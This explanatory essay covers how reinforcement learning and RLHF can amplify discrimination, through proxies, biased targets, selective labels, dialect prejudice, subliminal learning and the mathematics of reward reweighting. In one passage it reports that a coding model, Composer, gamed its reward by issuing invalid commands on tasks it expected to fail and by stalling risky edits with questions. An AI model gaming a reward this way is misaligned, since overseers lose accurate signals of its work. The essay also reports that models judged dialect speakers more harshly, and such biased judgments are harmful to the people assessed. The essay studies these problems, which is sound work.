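# How reinforcement learning amplifies discriminatory and unlawful patterns that training data does not visibly contain

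## Basic ideas: learning from rewards and unlawful discrimination

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. Companies use it to choose advertisements and shape chatbots' answers, among other things. A system trained this way can treat people worse because of their race, sex or age, or break the law in some other way, even when nobody can find a discriminatory or unlawful example in its training data.

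### Learning from rewards

A recruitment website might show recruiters a ranked list of applicants. Its ranking system earns a reward of 1 when the recruiter clicks on the top applicant and 0 otherwise. The system's policy is its rule, usually probabilistic, for choosing an action in a given situation. For a vacancy with forty applicants, the policy gives each applicant a probability of being ranked first. These probabilities may be nearly equal at the start. During training, the system chooses with some randomness, records which choices earned clicks, and makes those choices more likely. After some thousands of lists, the applicants near the top have whatever features went with clicks in the past, although nobody has defined what makes a good applicant.

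*In-Session Personalization for Talent Search* (Geyik, Dialani and colleagues, 2018) describes a real system at LinkedIn that comes close to this. A recruiter enters little more than a job title, sees candidates one at a time and rates each as a good or bad fit. After every rating, the system re-ranks the candidates it has not yet shown.

The usual alternative, supervised learning, learns from labelled examples. An engineer supplies old applications, each marked "hired" or "rejected", and the model learns to predict the mark. A reward grades what the system did without giving the right answer, so training can strengthen behaviour that no example contained. The system's own actions also determine what gets graded. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) points out that the current policy depends on data that earlier versions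 collected and affects the data from which later versions will learn. This kind of cycle, in which decisions shape the data for later decisions, is called a feedback loop. A company also creates one when it retrains a supervised model on the results of its own selections.

A ranker that always shows the applicants with the best click record collects no new data on the others. Exploration means choosing an option to learn about it, even when another currently looks better. The standard example of this trade-off is the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several machines with unknown payoffs, learns about each only by playing it, and wants the largest total winnings. If the gambler also has some information about each machine before playing, as a recruiter has each applicant's CV, the problem is a contextual bandit.

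Full reinforcement learning differs from a bandit problem in that an action can change the situation the system faces next. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a city's buildings. Deciding which ones to inspect this year is a bandit problem. Planning a maintenance schedule calls for full reinforcement learning, because this year's repairs change the state of the buildings next year.

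Exploration can greatly change who gets an interview. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) used a Fortune 500 company's records to work out whom two screening algorithms would have picked. Of the applicants the company's recruiters interviewed, 9.4 per cent were Black or Hispanic. A supervised model that chose the applicants who looked most likely to be hired would have cut that share to 4.2 per cent. A contextual bandit that scored applicants by the highest plausible estimate of that likelihood, and so favoured those on whom it had little data, would have raised it to 24.3 per cent. Neither algorithm had a diversity target. Both also appeared to pick better than the recruiters. The estimated share of interviewees who would be hired was 32 per cent for the supervised model, 27 per cent for the bandit and 10 per cent for the recruiters. These hiring rates are statistical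 inferences, because nobody knows how applicants who were never interviewed would have fared.

Chatbots need a different source of reward, since no click records whether an answer was any good. The common solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions.
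2. They collect people's preferences between alternative answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer by how much people would probably like it.
3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the standard set-up one question and one answer make up a whole episode, so RLHF is itself close to a contextual bandit.

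Since the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, developers restrain the last step. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the penalty has a weight of 1/β. The number β is then the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the harder training pushes towards high reward, and at the optimum the odds of a favoured answer grow exponentially with it. (Lambert uses the same letter for the inverse, so that a larger value there keeps the model closer to its starting point.)

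### What discrimination law forbids

The law forbids certain unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex or age. American lawyers distinguish two kinds of violation. Disparate treatment means treating somebody worse because of a protected characteristic. An employer who sets a ranking system to push applicants over fifty to the bottom of the list commits disparate treatment, as would one who did the same by hand. Disparate impact, which European law calls indirect discrimination, means that a neutral rule produces worse results for a protected group without adequate justification.

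Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, gives an example that applies well to learning systems. A company defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people live further from the city centre and depend on worse transport, so they arrive late more often. The definition does not mention origin and applies to everyone alike, but if people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, it puts them at a disadvantage, even if they outperform their colleagues in every other respect.

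A simple measure of such a gap is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. If the ranker puts 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women on the first page, the ratio for women is 0.6. A low ratio does not prove that the rule is unlawful, because the employer may be able to justify it. How vigorously governments pursue disparate impact also varies between countries and over time.

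Whether an output is socially abhorrent is a separate question from whether it is illegal. If a chatbot tells a racist joke to a user who asked for one, most people would find the joke repugnant, but in many places no law forbids it. Unfair treatment can also be legal. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most discrimination statutes do not apply when an AI system sorts people into new classes that do not correlate with any protected characteristic, even if the sorting reinforces social inequality.

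Conversely, some unlawful conduct looks harmless one decision at a time. A recruiter who sees one list of candidates with a man at the top has no reason to object. Only a count over thousands of lists shows that women with the same qualifications rank lower. Similarly, price differences that are trivial individually can add up to one group consistently paying more. A test for offensive language will not detect these patterns. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, cite research in which models described African Americans in positive terms when asked directly, but assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs when dialect was the only cue.

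### Reproducing, enlarging and creating a pattern

People use the word "amplification" for three different events, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

A system may simply reproduce a pattern already in its data. In the 1980s, a British medical school wrote a program to sort its applications and modelled it on earlier admission files. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes the British Medical Journal's conclusion that the program introduced no new bias and reflected the bias already in the admissions system.

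Amplification, in the strict sense, means increasing a pattern's rate or size beyond its level in the data or the starting model. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of English learners, measures it as the gap between two groups in the model's output minus the gap in the data. If men lead women by 10 percentage points in the old files and by 40 in the recommendations, the amplification is 30 points. Amplification can occur without rewards. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) reports on image generators trained on a collection of faces that was 58 per cent female. The base model produced roughly that proportion of women, while models that built up more abstract representations produced a higher proportion.

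Rewards can enlarge a difference especially directly. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a tool that suggests code to programmers. In a simplified version, the tool receives a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The best policy therefore shows every suggestion with a chance above 25 per cent and none with a chance below it. Suppose the same scheme governed which applicants a recruiter sees, and recruiters clicked on 26 per cent of men and 24 per cent of equally qualified women. If the policy could tell applicants apart only by sex, this gap of two percentage points would lead it to show every man and no women.

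Creating a pattern means producing a difference that was in neither the training data nor the starting model. Marin-Llobet and colleagues point to experiments on selection tasks in which language models developed preferences between social groups, although the researchers had controlled the candidates' actual quality. The groups were invented, so the models could not have had an earlier prejudice about them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also count the models' preference for text written by other models as a bias absent from the training data, but this is an inference and a weaker case. Much of the evidence they gather concerns finished models, and they ask companies for access to versions from successive training stages so that researchers can separate the effects of the original training text from those of RLHF. Until researchers can separate these effects, bias in a chatbot is poor evidence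 about reinforcement learning in particular.

### Four routes from clean-looking data to discriminatory results

The discriminatory pattern may be in the data but hidden in variables or labels that seem neutral. A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a protected characteristic, as a postcode often does about race. Deleting the race column leaves the postcode in place. Words can also be proxies. Li and colleagues recall that Amazon drew wide criticism for a screening algorithm that marked down CVs containing the word "women", as in the captaincy of a women's crew team. Discrimination is harder to spot in labels, because a label such as "rarely late" reads like a plain fact about an employee.

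The reward can also carry the pattern even when the data is sound. For example, applicant files may be fully accurate and balanced, while recruiters click slightly less often on foreign-sounding names. An auditor could read every file without finding anything wrong, because the bias exists only in the clicks, which training maximises. In RLHF, bias can enter the same way through the people who compare answers.

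A system that chooses its own data can create a difference where none existed. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally good and recruiters have no prejudice, but the first few people shown from one group happen to get no clicks. A ranker that explores too little stops showing that group, so it collects no further evidence about it and never corrects the mistake. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a similar loop in policing. Officers pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with many immigrants and average crime, so they record more crime there than elsewhere, and the records then seem to justify the attention.

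Finally, the system may discover a strategy that earns reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report two such discoveries by Composer, a programming model trained on the reactions of live users. The company, Cursor, had been discarding cases in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Nobody had demonstrated either strategy to the model. Both were lawful, but the same process can reinforce unlawful strategies if the reward does not reflect the law. For example, a recruitment system that also controlled reminder messages might raise its click rate by not reminding older applicants and letting their applications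 lapse.

One deployed system may combine several of these routes, and they call for different remedies. Cleaning the training data can remove a proxy or a bad label, but it doesn't address the recruiters' habits, the group that the ranker stopped showing, or the reminders that were never sent.

### Learning continuously and training in rounds

How a failure develops depends on whether the system keeps learning after release. LinkedIn's design adjusts within a single search. Cursor's code-suggestion tool, which handles over 400 million requests a day, needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather the data for the next training step. The company can also release an improved version of Composer as often as every five hours. Most other language model providers, according to Jackson and colleagues, train on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers and release a new model every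 few months. Lambert notes that the model produced by reinforcement learning is often the one users get.

A flaw in a frozen model persists until the next release. Testers can reproduce it, and everyone who uses the model is exposed to it. A feedback loop can still form through people, though more slowly. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite hiring experiments in which participants adopted a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. They argue that such decisions then enter the text and feedback that developers use to train the next model. The experiments support the claim that people adopt a system's bias. They did not measure whether the resulting decisions enter later training data, though this is plausible.

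When a model learns continuously, its flaws can change after it has been tested. A fairness test describes only the version tested, which may be replaced the same day, and a small early skew can reinforce itself over many updates before anyone checks again. Cursor tests each version of Composer before release, but monitoring over time revealed a steady fall in how often the model edited code. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users notice when a tool fails them. That seems right for programmers, who can see that their code does not work. But a recruiter with a satisfactory list of applicants cannot tell who is missing from it, and the missing applicants have no chance to give the system feedback.

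## How discriminatory patterns hide in data that looks clean

An employer who wants to keep race or sex out of a ranking system will usually start by deleting the columns that record them. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, call this "fairness through unawareness" and use parole decisions to show its weakness. If a developer removes ethnic origin from the files but keeps the number of previous offences, that number may still reflect past racial bias in policing. Most data is affected by past bias in some way, so the developer must either discard nearly all of it or keep biased data.

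For text, the equivalent precaution is a filter that removes slurs and other offensive words. Such a filter leaves a lender's files unchanged if every sentence is polite, even if the loan officers rejected applicants from one district more often than applicants from other districts.

### Harmless variables that add up to a protected characteristic

Other data about a person often indicates whether they belong to a protected group, which computer scientists call redundant encoding. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a 2009 study that predicted whether Facebook users were gay from the share of their friends who described themselves as gay men. A list of friends could therefore indicate a user's sexual orientation even if the user had left that question blank.

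Combinations of variables are harder to spot. In *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) imagine a company that finds a group of people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. Ninety per cent of the group have dark skin, but neither the car, the postcode nor the birth year would look suspicious in a file.

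A small example shows how far this can go. Suppose a town has a northern and a southern district, each with one school. Most families in group A sent their children to the nearest school. Under an old bussing scheme, most children in group B went to the school across town. Of 400 people who now apply for a job, 200 belong to each group:

| Postcode | School | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
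| North | North | 90 | 10 |
| North | South | 10 | 90 |
| South | North | 10 | 90 |
| South | South | 90 | 10 |

Each postcode has 100 applicants from each group, and so does each school. An auditor who compares postcode or school alone with group membership will find zero correlation. But anyone who uses both columns to check whether an applicant went to the nearest school can guess the applicant's group correctly 90 per cent of the time.

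A model will combine the postcode and school columns if doing so helps it predict past decisions. Suppose that recruiters used to hire 30 per cent of group A and 15 per cent of group B, from applicants with the same mix of postcodes and schools. The past hiring rate was 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 15, or 28.5 per cent, among people who went to the nearest school, and 16.5 per cent among the others. A model trained only on postcode and school, with no column for group, will reproduce these two rates as scores. If the employer invites the higher-scoring half, it will invite 180 people from group A and 20 from group B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.11.

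### A formal definition of proxy discrimination

Correlation alone is a poor test for proxies, because almost everything about a person correlates a little with race, sex or age. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) adds a causal condition. It defines a proxy as an intermediate calculation inside the model that is closely associated with the protected characteristic and also affects the decision.

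To do this, they split the model into two parts. The first part computes an intermediate value X, and the second computes the decision from X and the other inputs. If Z is the protected characteristic, the strength of the association is

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The result is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each completely determines the other. The influence of X is the probability that the decision changes when a randomly chosen person's X replaces the applicant's own and the other inputs stay the same. A model makes proxy use of Z if some intermediate value exceeds chosen thresholds for both association and influence.

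In the town example, X is whether the applicant went to the nearest school. Its association with group membership is 0.36, while postcode alone and school alone each have an association of 0. Half of all swaps change the decision, so the influence is 0.5. Any reasonable pair of thresholds would flag this model.

The formula counts uncertainty in both directions because almost any protected characteristic can be predicted from enough columns, so a one-way test would flag nearly every model. Datta and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank that lends in one mostly white and one mostly Black postcode, perhaps because both are suburban. An applicant's postcode reveals race, but the bank's rule does not depend on race, so the definition correctly finds no proxy use. Another bank selects the white postcodes and disguises this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest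 in borrowing and will probably decline. Its approvals no longer correlate with race either, so an auditor would have to examine the model's code, not just compare outcomes, to tell the two banks apart.

Under this definition, proxy use becomes proxy discrimination only when someone judges that use unacceptable. Datta and colleagues leave that judgement to people because the law sometimes excuses the use of a proxy. In a Japanese credit dataset, for instance, unemployment was associated with gender, but a lender could argue that it needs to know whether an applicant has a job.

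Researchers tested what happens when a developer deletes the protected column. They removed gender from about 48,000 demographic records and trained a decision tree, a model that sorts records through a series of questions, to predict who earned more than $50,000. In their scenario, a bank uses the predictions to approve loans. The tree's first question was about relationship status, whose values included "husband" and "wife" and so could still reveal gender. The researchers' software detected this and reduced the influence of relationship status by simplifying another part of the tree. Such repairs generally make a model less accurate.

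The method requires the model's code and a dataset that records the protected characteristic. It can also miss proxies that are individually weak but numerous enough to have a large combined influence. Large neural networks are likely to contain such proxies, but Datta and colleagues left those networks to future work.

### Predicting cost when the aim is to treat illness

A model can also discriminate because it predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The score came from a prediction model that did not learn from rewards, but the finding matters for reinforcement learning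 because a developer who picks a reward must also choose what to measure.

Outside researchers rarely see a deployed algorithm's inputs, scores and objective together. Obermeyer and colleagues had all three, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The inputs did not include race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

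This happened because the algorithm predicted medical spending, about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and care for white patients cost $4,995. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Because of this gap, an algorithm that predicted cost accurately would underestimate how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have approved it.

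To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing the healthier white patients just above a cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They then trained three new models in the same way and changed only the target. The table shows the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent:

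| Target of prediction | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three targets are defensible, and the models perform fairly similarly on costs and illness, but the share of Black patients in the selected group nearly doubles from one model to another. The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that followed the score alone.

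The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They did this without adding race to the inputs or changing the training method.

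Adding more inputs would not necessarily have helped. If people who live far from a clinic get less treatment, including distance makes a model's cost forecast more accurate, but it also lowers these people's risk scores even though they are no healthier than anyone else. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same kind of hospital programme to study which risk factors a model should include when its target is biased.

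### Outcomes known only for the people who were accepted

A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns how well someone works only by hiring them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named this difficulty. The data may measure the right outcome, and every recorded outcome may be true, but the records leave out everyone the decision-maker rejected.

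Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 60 in each group would do it well. Recruiters hire 50 people from group A, of whom 30 succeed, and only 20 from group B. The success rate that an analyst calculates for group B could then be any of the following:

- **60 per cent.** The recruiters chose more or less at random within group B, so 12 of the 20 succeed. The analyst looks only at people who got the job and arrives at the true figure, though from a small sample.
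- **12 per cent.** The recruiters chose in the same way, but the analyst treats everyone without a record of success as a failure. The figure for group A is 30 per cent.
- **90 per cent.** The recruiters held group B to a higher standard, and 18 of the 20 succeed. Group B now looks better than group A, because the recruiters treated it worse.

The error can therefore go in either direction. Checking the entries in the file will not show which, because the missing facts are about people who never had the chance to succeed or fail.

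Analysts can recover some of the missing information if decision-makers differ in strictness. When applications are assigned to recruiters at random, lenient recruiters hire some people whom strict ones would have rejected, and analysts can see how those people perform. Without such differences, the organisation has to accept some people it would normally reject to learn this. A system that learns from its own selections keeps creating such gaps in its data, even if its first dataset had none.

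People can also be missing from the data before anyone makes a decision about them. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes Street Bump, an app that Boston used to collect data on road conditions from volunteers' phones as they drove. If poorer residents own fewer smartphones, the app will record fewer of the potholes in their neighbourhoods. The city knew of this risk and aimed to correct for it.

### Prejudice triggered by dialect

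A language model's training text is too large for anyone to read, and a point of grammar may be the cue that triggers a prejudice. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear one speaker use two varieties of a language and rate what they think are two people. Differences in the ratings reflect attitudes to the varieties.

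Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and in Standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning. Without mentioning race in the prompts, they asked what the writer of each text was like, what job the writer might have, or how a court should treat the writer. They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to different answers.

The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated the African American English texts with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical criminal trial where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted speakers of African American English 68.7 per cent of the time and speakers of Standard American English 62.1 per cent of the time. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of African American English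 speakers and 22.8 per cent of Standard American English speakers.

Training with human feedback had improved the models' answers to questions that named African Americans, but it left the dialect prejudice in place. Reward models can also have a dialect bias. A search of the training text for racist statements would probably have missed much of the cause, because a model can learn the prejudice from many ordinary sentences if a dialect appears more often in some contexts than in others.

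GPT-4 came out in 2023, so these percentages do not show how strong the prejudice is in the models of late 2026, which were trained differently. Developers can repeat the paired-text test on any new model. Asking the model for its opinion of African Americans is not a substitute, because the older models did well on that question and still showed prejudice on the paired-text test.

### Traits that pass through meaningless data

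Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. They might expect such text to be harmless if it has nothing to do with people. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Subliminal Learning*, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely repeated their procedure:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
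2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model to imitate the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the cat far more often than before, although it has seen only numbers.

The most important condition is that teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this, simplified here. If the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount Δ, its output on any given input differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to changes in the weights. Training the student to copy the teacher by minimising squared error changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The component of this change in the direction of Δ is proportional to ‖JΔ‖²,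 which cannot be negative. Copying the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or, at worst, at right angles to that direction. If the student starts from different weights, its J is also different and the guarantee no longer holds.

The argument covers one very small training step and does not establish how large the effect will be. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in models whose weights are public. It depended on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's original weights and learns a small addition to them. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. The instructions accompanying each conversation also had to match those used in training. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training at one LoRA setting, it mentioned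 them in 50.4 per cent of answers with the training instructions and 12.9 per cent with no instructions. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains them, so LoRA may or may not explain those results.

Cloud and colleagues showed subliminal learning in imitation training, but not in reinforcement learning, where the student never copies a teacher's text. In a later experiment, reported in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write the number sequences itself, and a judge model with a favourite animal picked the best and worst of each batch. Training on these choices made the student favour the judge's animal more, and training on the reversed choices made it favour that animal less. This setup is closer to reinforcement learning,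 but the student learned from a fixed set of comparisons, and the effect was clearer for some animals than for others.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) was the first demonstration that reinforcement learning can pass on a preference through text that appears unrelated to it. Small "student" models wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge model with a favourite animal supplied the reward. The researchers compared each student with a twin whose judge preferred a different animal. They found a shift in the judge's direction in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, text type and animals. The shift typically changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by only about 7 per cent between the twins, and it rarely altered the students' answers. The transfer stopped when Kim and Choi removed the difference between the two judges' scores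 and left the rest of the reward unchanged. Judges built on a different model from the student's produced no detectable transfer.

Some of the students also shifted slightly when the judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. None of these experiments tested prejudice against a protected group. Such a prejudice could plausibly pass between closely related models in the same way, but on the evidence so far, this is a much less likely source of discrimination than a postcode or a badly chosen target.

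### What inspecting the data can rule out

Inspection works well for checking specific suspicions, such as that a file contains a column for race, has too few records from some group, or includes a single variable that closely tracks a protected characteristic. To look for combinations of variables, an auditor can train a separate model to predict the protected characteristic from all the other columns. In the example of the town, this model would be right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If a capable model does no better than guessing, strong proxies for that characteristic are unlikely. If it does succeed, the data contain information about the characteristic, but the auditor still has to examine the decision-making model to find out whether it uses that information.

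Testing data for racial proxies requires a record of each person's race, so an organisation that deletes this information or never collects it cannot run the test. It is often better to keep the protected characteristic for auditors and withhold it from the model.

Auditors can sometimes detect a biased target as well. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a method called AEquity to the health-cost problem. Using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, the method identified whether total costs, avoidable costs or chronic conditions would be the least biased target. But Obermeyer and colleagues had already proposed these targets. Somebody first has to think of a better target, and the organisation must have recorded it.

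Other questions have no answer in the data. Kusner and Loftus note that different causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well. Records of visa decisions might look identical whether officials considered an applicant's religion or only the country of origin. Choosing between these explanations takes an experiment or knowledge of how the office works. An auditor also cannot tell from a file of accepted applicants how the rejected ones would have done. For model-generated text, the useful evidence is a record of which model produced it and which base model that model came from, because the text itself may contain only numbers.

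## How optimising a reward magnifies a small bias

A developer can check the training data and record a system's base model, yet still end up with a biased system. Suppose the starting model gives a biased answer one time in ten, and that answer earns a slightly higher reward than the alternatives, perhaps because of the habits of the people whose judgements trained the reward model. Training can then make the biased answer the usual one. The increase in its rate can be calculated with school algebra.

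### How training reweights the starting model

Some notation makes the RLHF objective, reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model, exact. For a given prompt, let P₀(y) be the probability that the starting model produces output y, P(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the P that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × D(P, P₀)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[P(y)/P₀(y)] over the trained model's outputs. It is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the penalty as a deterrent to raising the probability of outputs that were unlikely at the start. A larger β weakens the penalty.

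The best possible P has a simple form:

P*(y) = P₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Each output's starting probability is multiplied by a weight, exp(β × r(y)), which grows exponentially with the output's reward, r(y). Dividing by Z, the average weight under the starting model, makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this in a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = (1/β) × {log[P*(y)/P₀(y)] + log Z}. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

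(1/β) × [log Z − D(P, P*)]

The term log Z does not depend on P, and D is never negative. The objective is therefore largest when D(P, P*) is zero, which happens only when P equals P*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. A neutral reward therefore does not correct a biased starting model. If a model calls engineers "he" nine times out of ten and both pronouns get the same reward, the formula leaves the ratio at nine to one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that replacing the KL divergence with related measures of distance does not remove this dependence on the starting model.

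### From 10 per cent to 86 per cent

Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's outputs are biased and that each of them earns a reward 0.5 higher than any other output. The odds of a biased output start at 1 to 9. Since Z cancels when one probability is divided by another, training simply multiplies these odds by exp(0.5β):

| Optimisation strength β | Odds multiplied by | Rate of biased outputs |
|---|---|---|
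| 0 (starting model) | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 8 | 54.6 | 86% |

The reward is the same in every row. At β = 4, raising the rate to 45 per cent adds about 0.18 to the average reward and incurs a penalty of about 0.10. Raising it to 86 per cent instead would add 0.38 but incur a penalty of 0.40, so training stops well before that. At β = 8, the penalty for reaching 86 per cent is half as large, and the increase is worthwhile.

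The effect of a reward bias depends only on the product of β and the reward advantage. An advantage of 0.05 at β = 80 has the same effect as one of 0.5 at β = 8, so nobody can call a bias negligible without knowing how strongly training will optimise the reward.

### The covariance theorem

Real outputs that share a bias differ in other ways and earn different rewards. Shapira and colleagues cover this general case. Let g(y) be a number that measures some behaviour, such as 1 if an output contains a stereotype and 0 if it does not, and let w(y) = exp(β × r(y)) be the output's weight. The average of g after training is the starting model's average of g × w, divided by Z. Subtracting the starting average of g gives

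change in average g = Cov(g, w) / Z

The covariance, Cov(g, w), is the average of g × w minus the product of their separate averages, all under the starting model. It is positive when outputs with a high g tend to have a high weight. Since Z is always positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the exponential reward weight in the starting model's outputs. Evolutionary biologists use an equation of the same form, in which natural selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between the trait and fitness (*The Price equation program*, 2018).

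If g can only be 0 or 1, the theorem becomes

change in rate = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting rate, m₁ is the average weight of outputs that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the average weight of the others. In the example at β = 4, setting the reward of unbiased outputs to zero gives m₁ = 7.39, m₀ = 1 and Z = 1.64. The change is 0.09 × 6.39 / 1.64, or 35 percentage points, which matches the table.

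When β is small, the weight is close to 1 + β × r(y), and the change is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the difference in average reward between the two kinds of output. A developer who plans to use a small β can therefore predict the direction of the change by comparing the two average rewards.

The theorem does not depend on why an output earns its reward. Optimising against a reward model that neither rewards nor penalises a stereotype itself may still make the stereotype more frequent, if the starting model's stereotyped answers happen to be clearer or more detailed than its other answers.

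Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's false belief. Their theorem holds for any behaviour with a bounded numerical score, so it can be applied to discriminatory output. Doing so is still an inference, because their experiments did not measure whether real rewards favour discriminatory answers.

The theorem can also be used to compare groups, if g records a decision and the theorem is applied to each group separately. Suppose a model initially recommends half of the men and half of the women for interview. Recommending a man earns 0.2 more reward than rejecting him, while recommending or rejecting a woman earns the same reward. At β = 1 the model recommends 55 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women, an adverse impact ratio of 0.91. At β = 8 it recommends 83 per cent of the men but still 50 per cent of the women, and the ratio falls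 to 0.60.

### Picking the best of several answers

A reward model can amplify a bias without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in behaviour is then

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. The condition for growth is similar, but with the answer's rank in place of its exponential reward.

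If every biased answer outscores every unbiased one, the selected answer is biased whenever at least one of the N sampled answers is. If 10 per cent of answers are biased before selection, the rate among selected answers is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34 per cent for N = 4 and 81 per cent for N = 16. A reward advantage of 0.001 would have the same effect as one of 0.5, because selection depends only on the ranking. In practice, other differences between answers also affect their scores, so a tiny advantage has less effect.

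In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built models to test when optimising a reward magnifies a bias. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share of biased answers from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent when they were slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when the two kinds were about equally good.

### Slow growth, then fast

The reweighting formula describes the result of training that runs to completion. A different calculation shows how a bias grows during training and why an early check may miss it.

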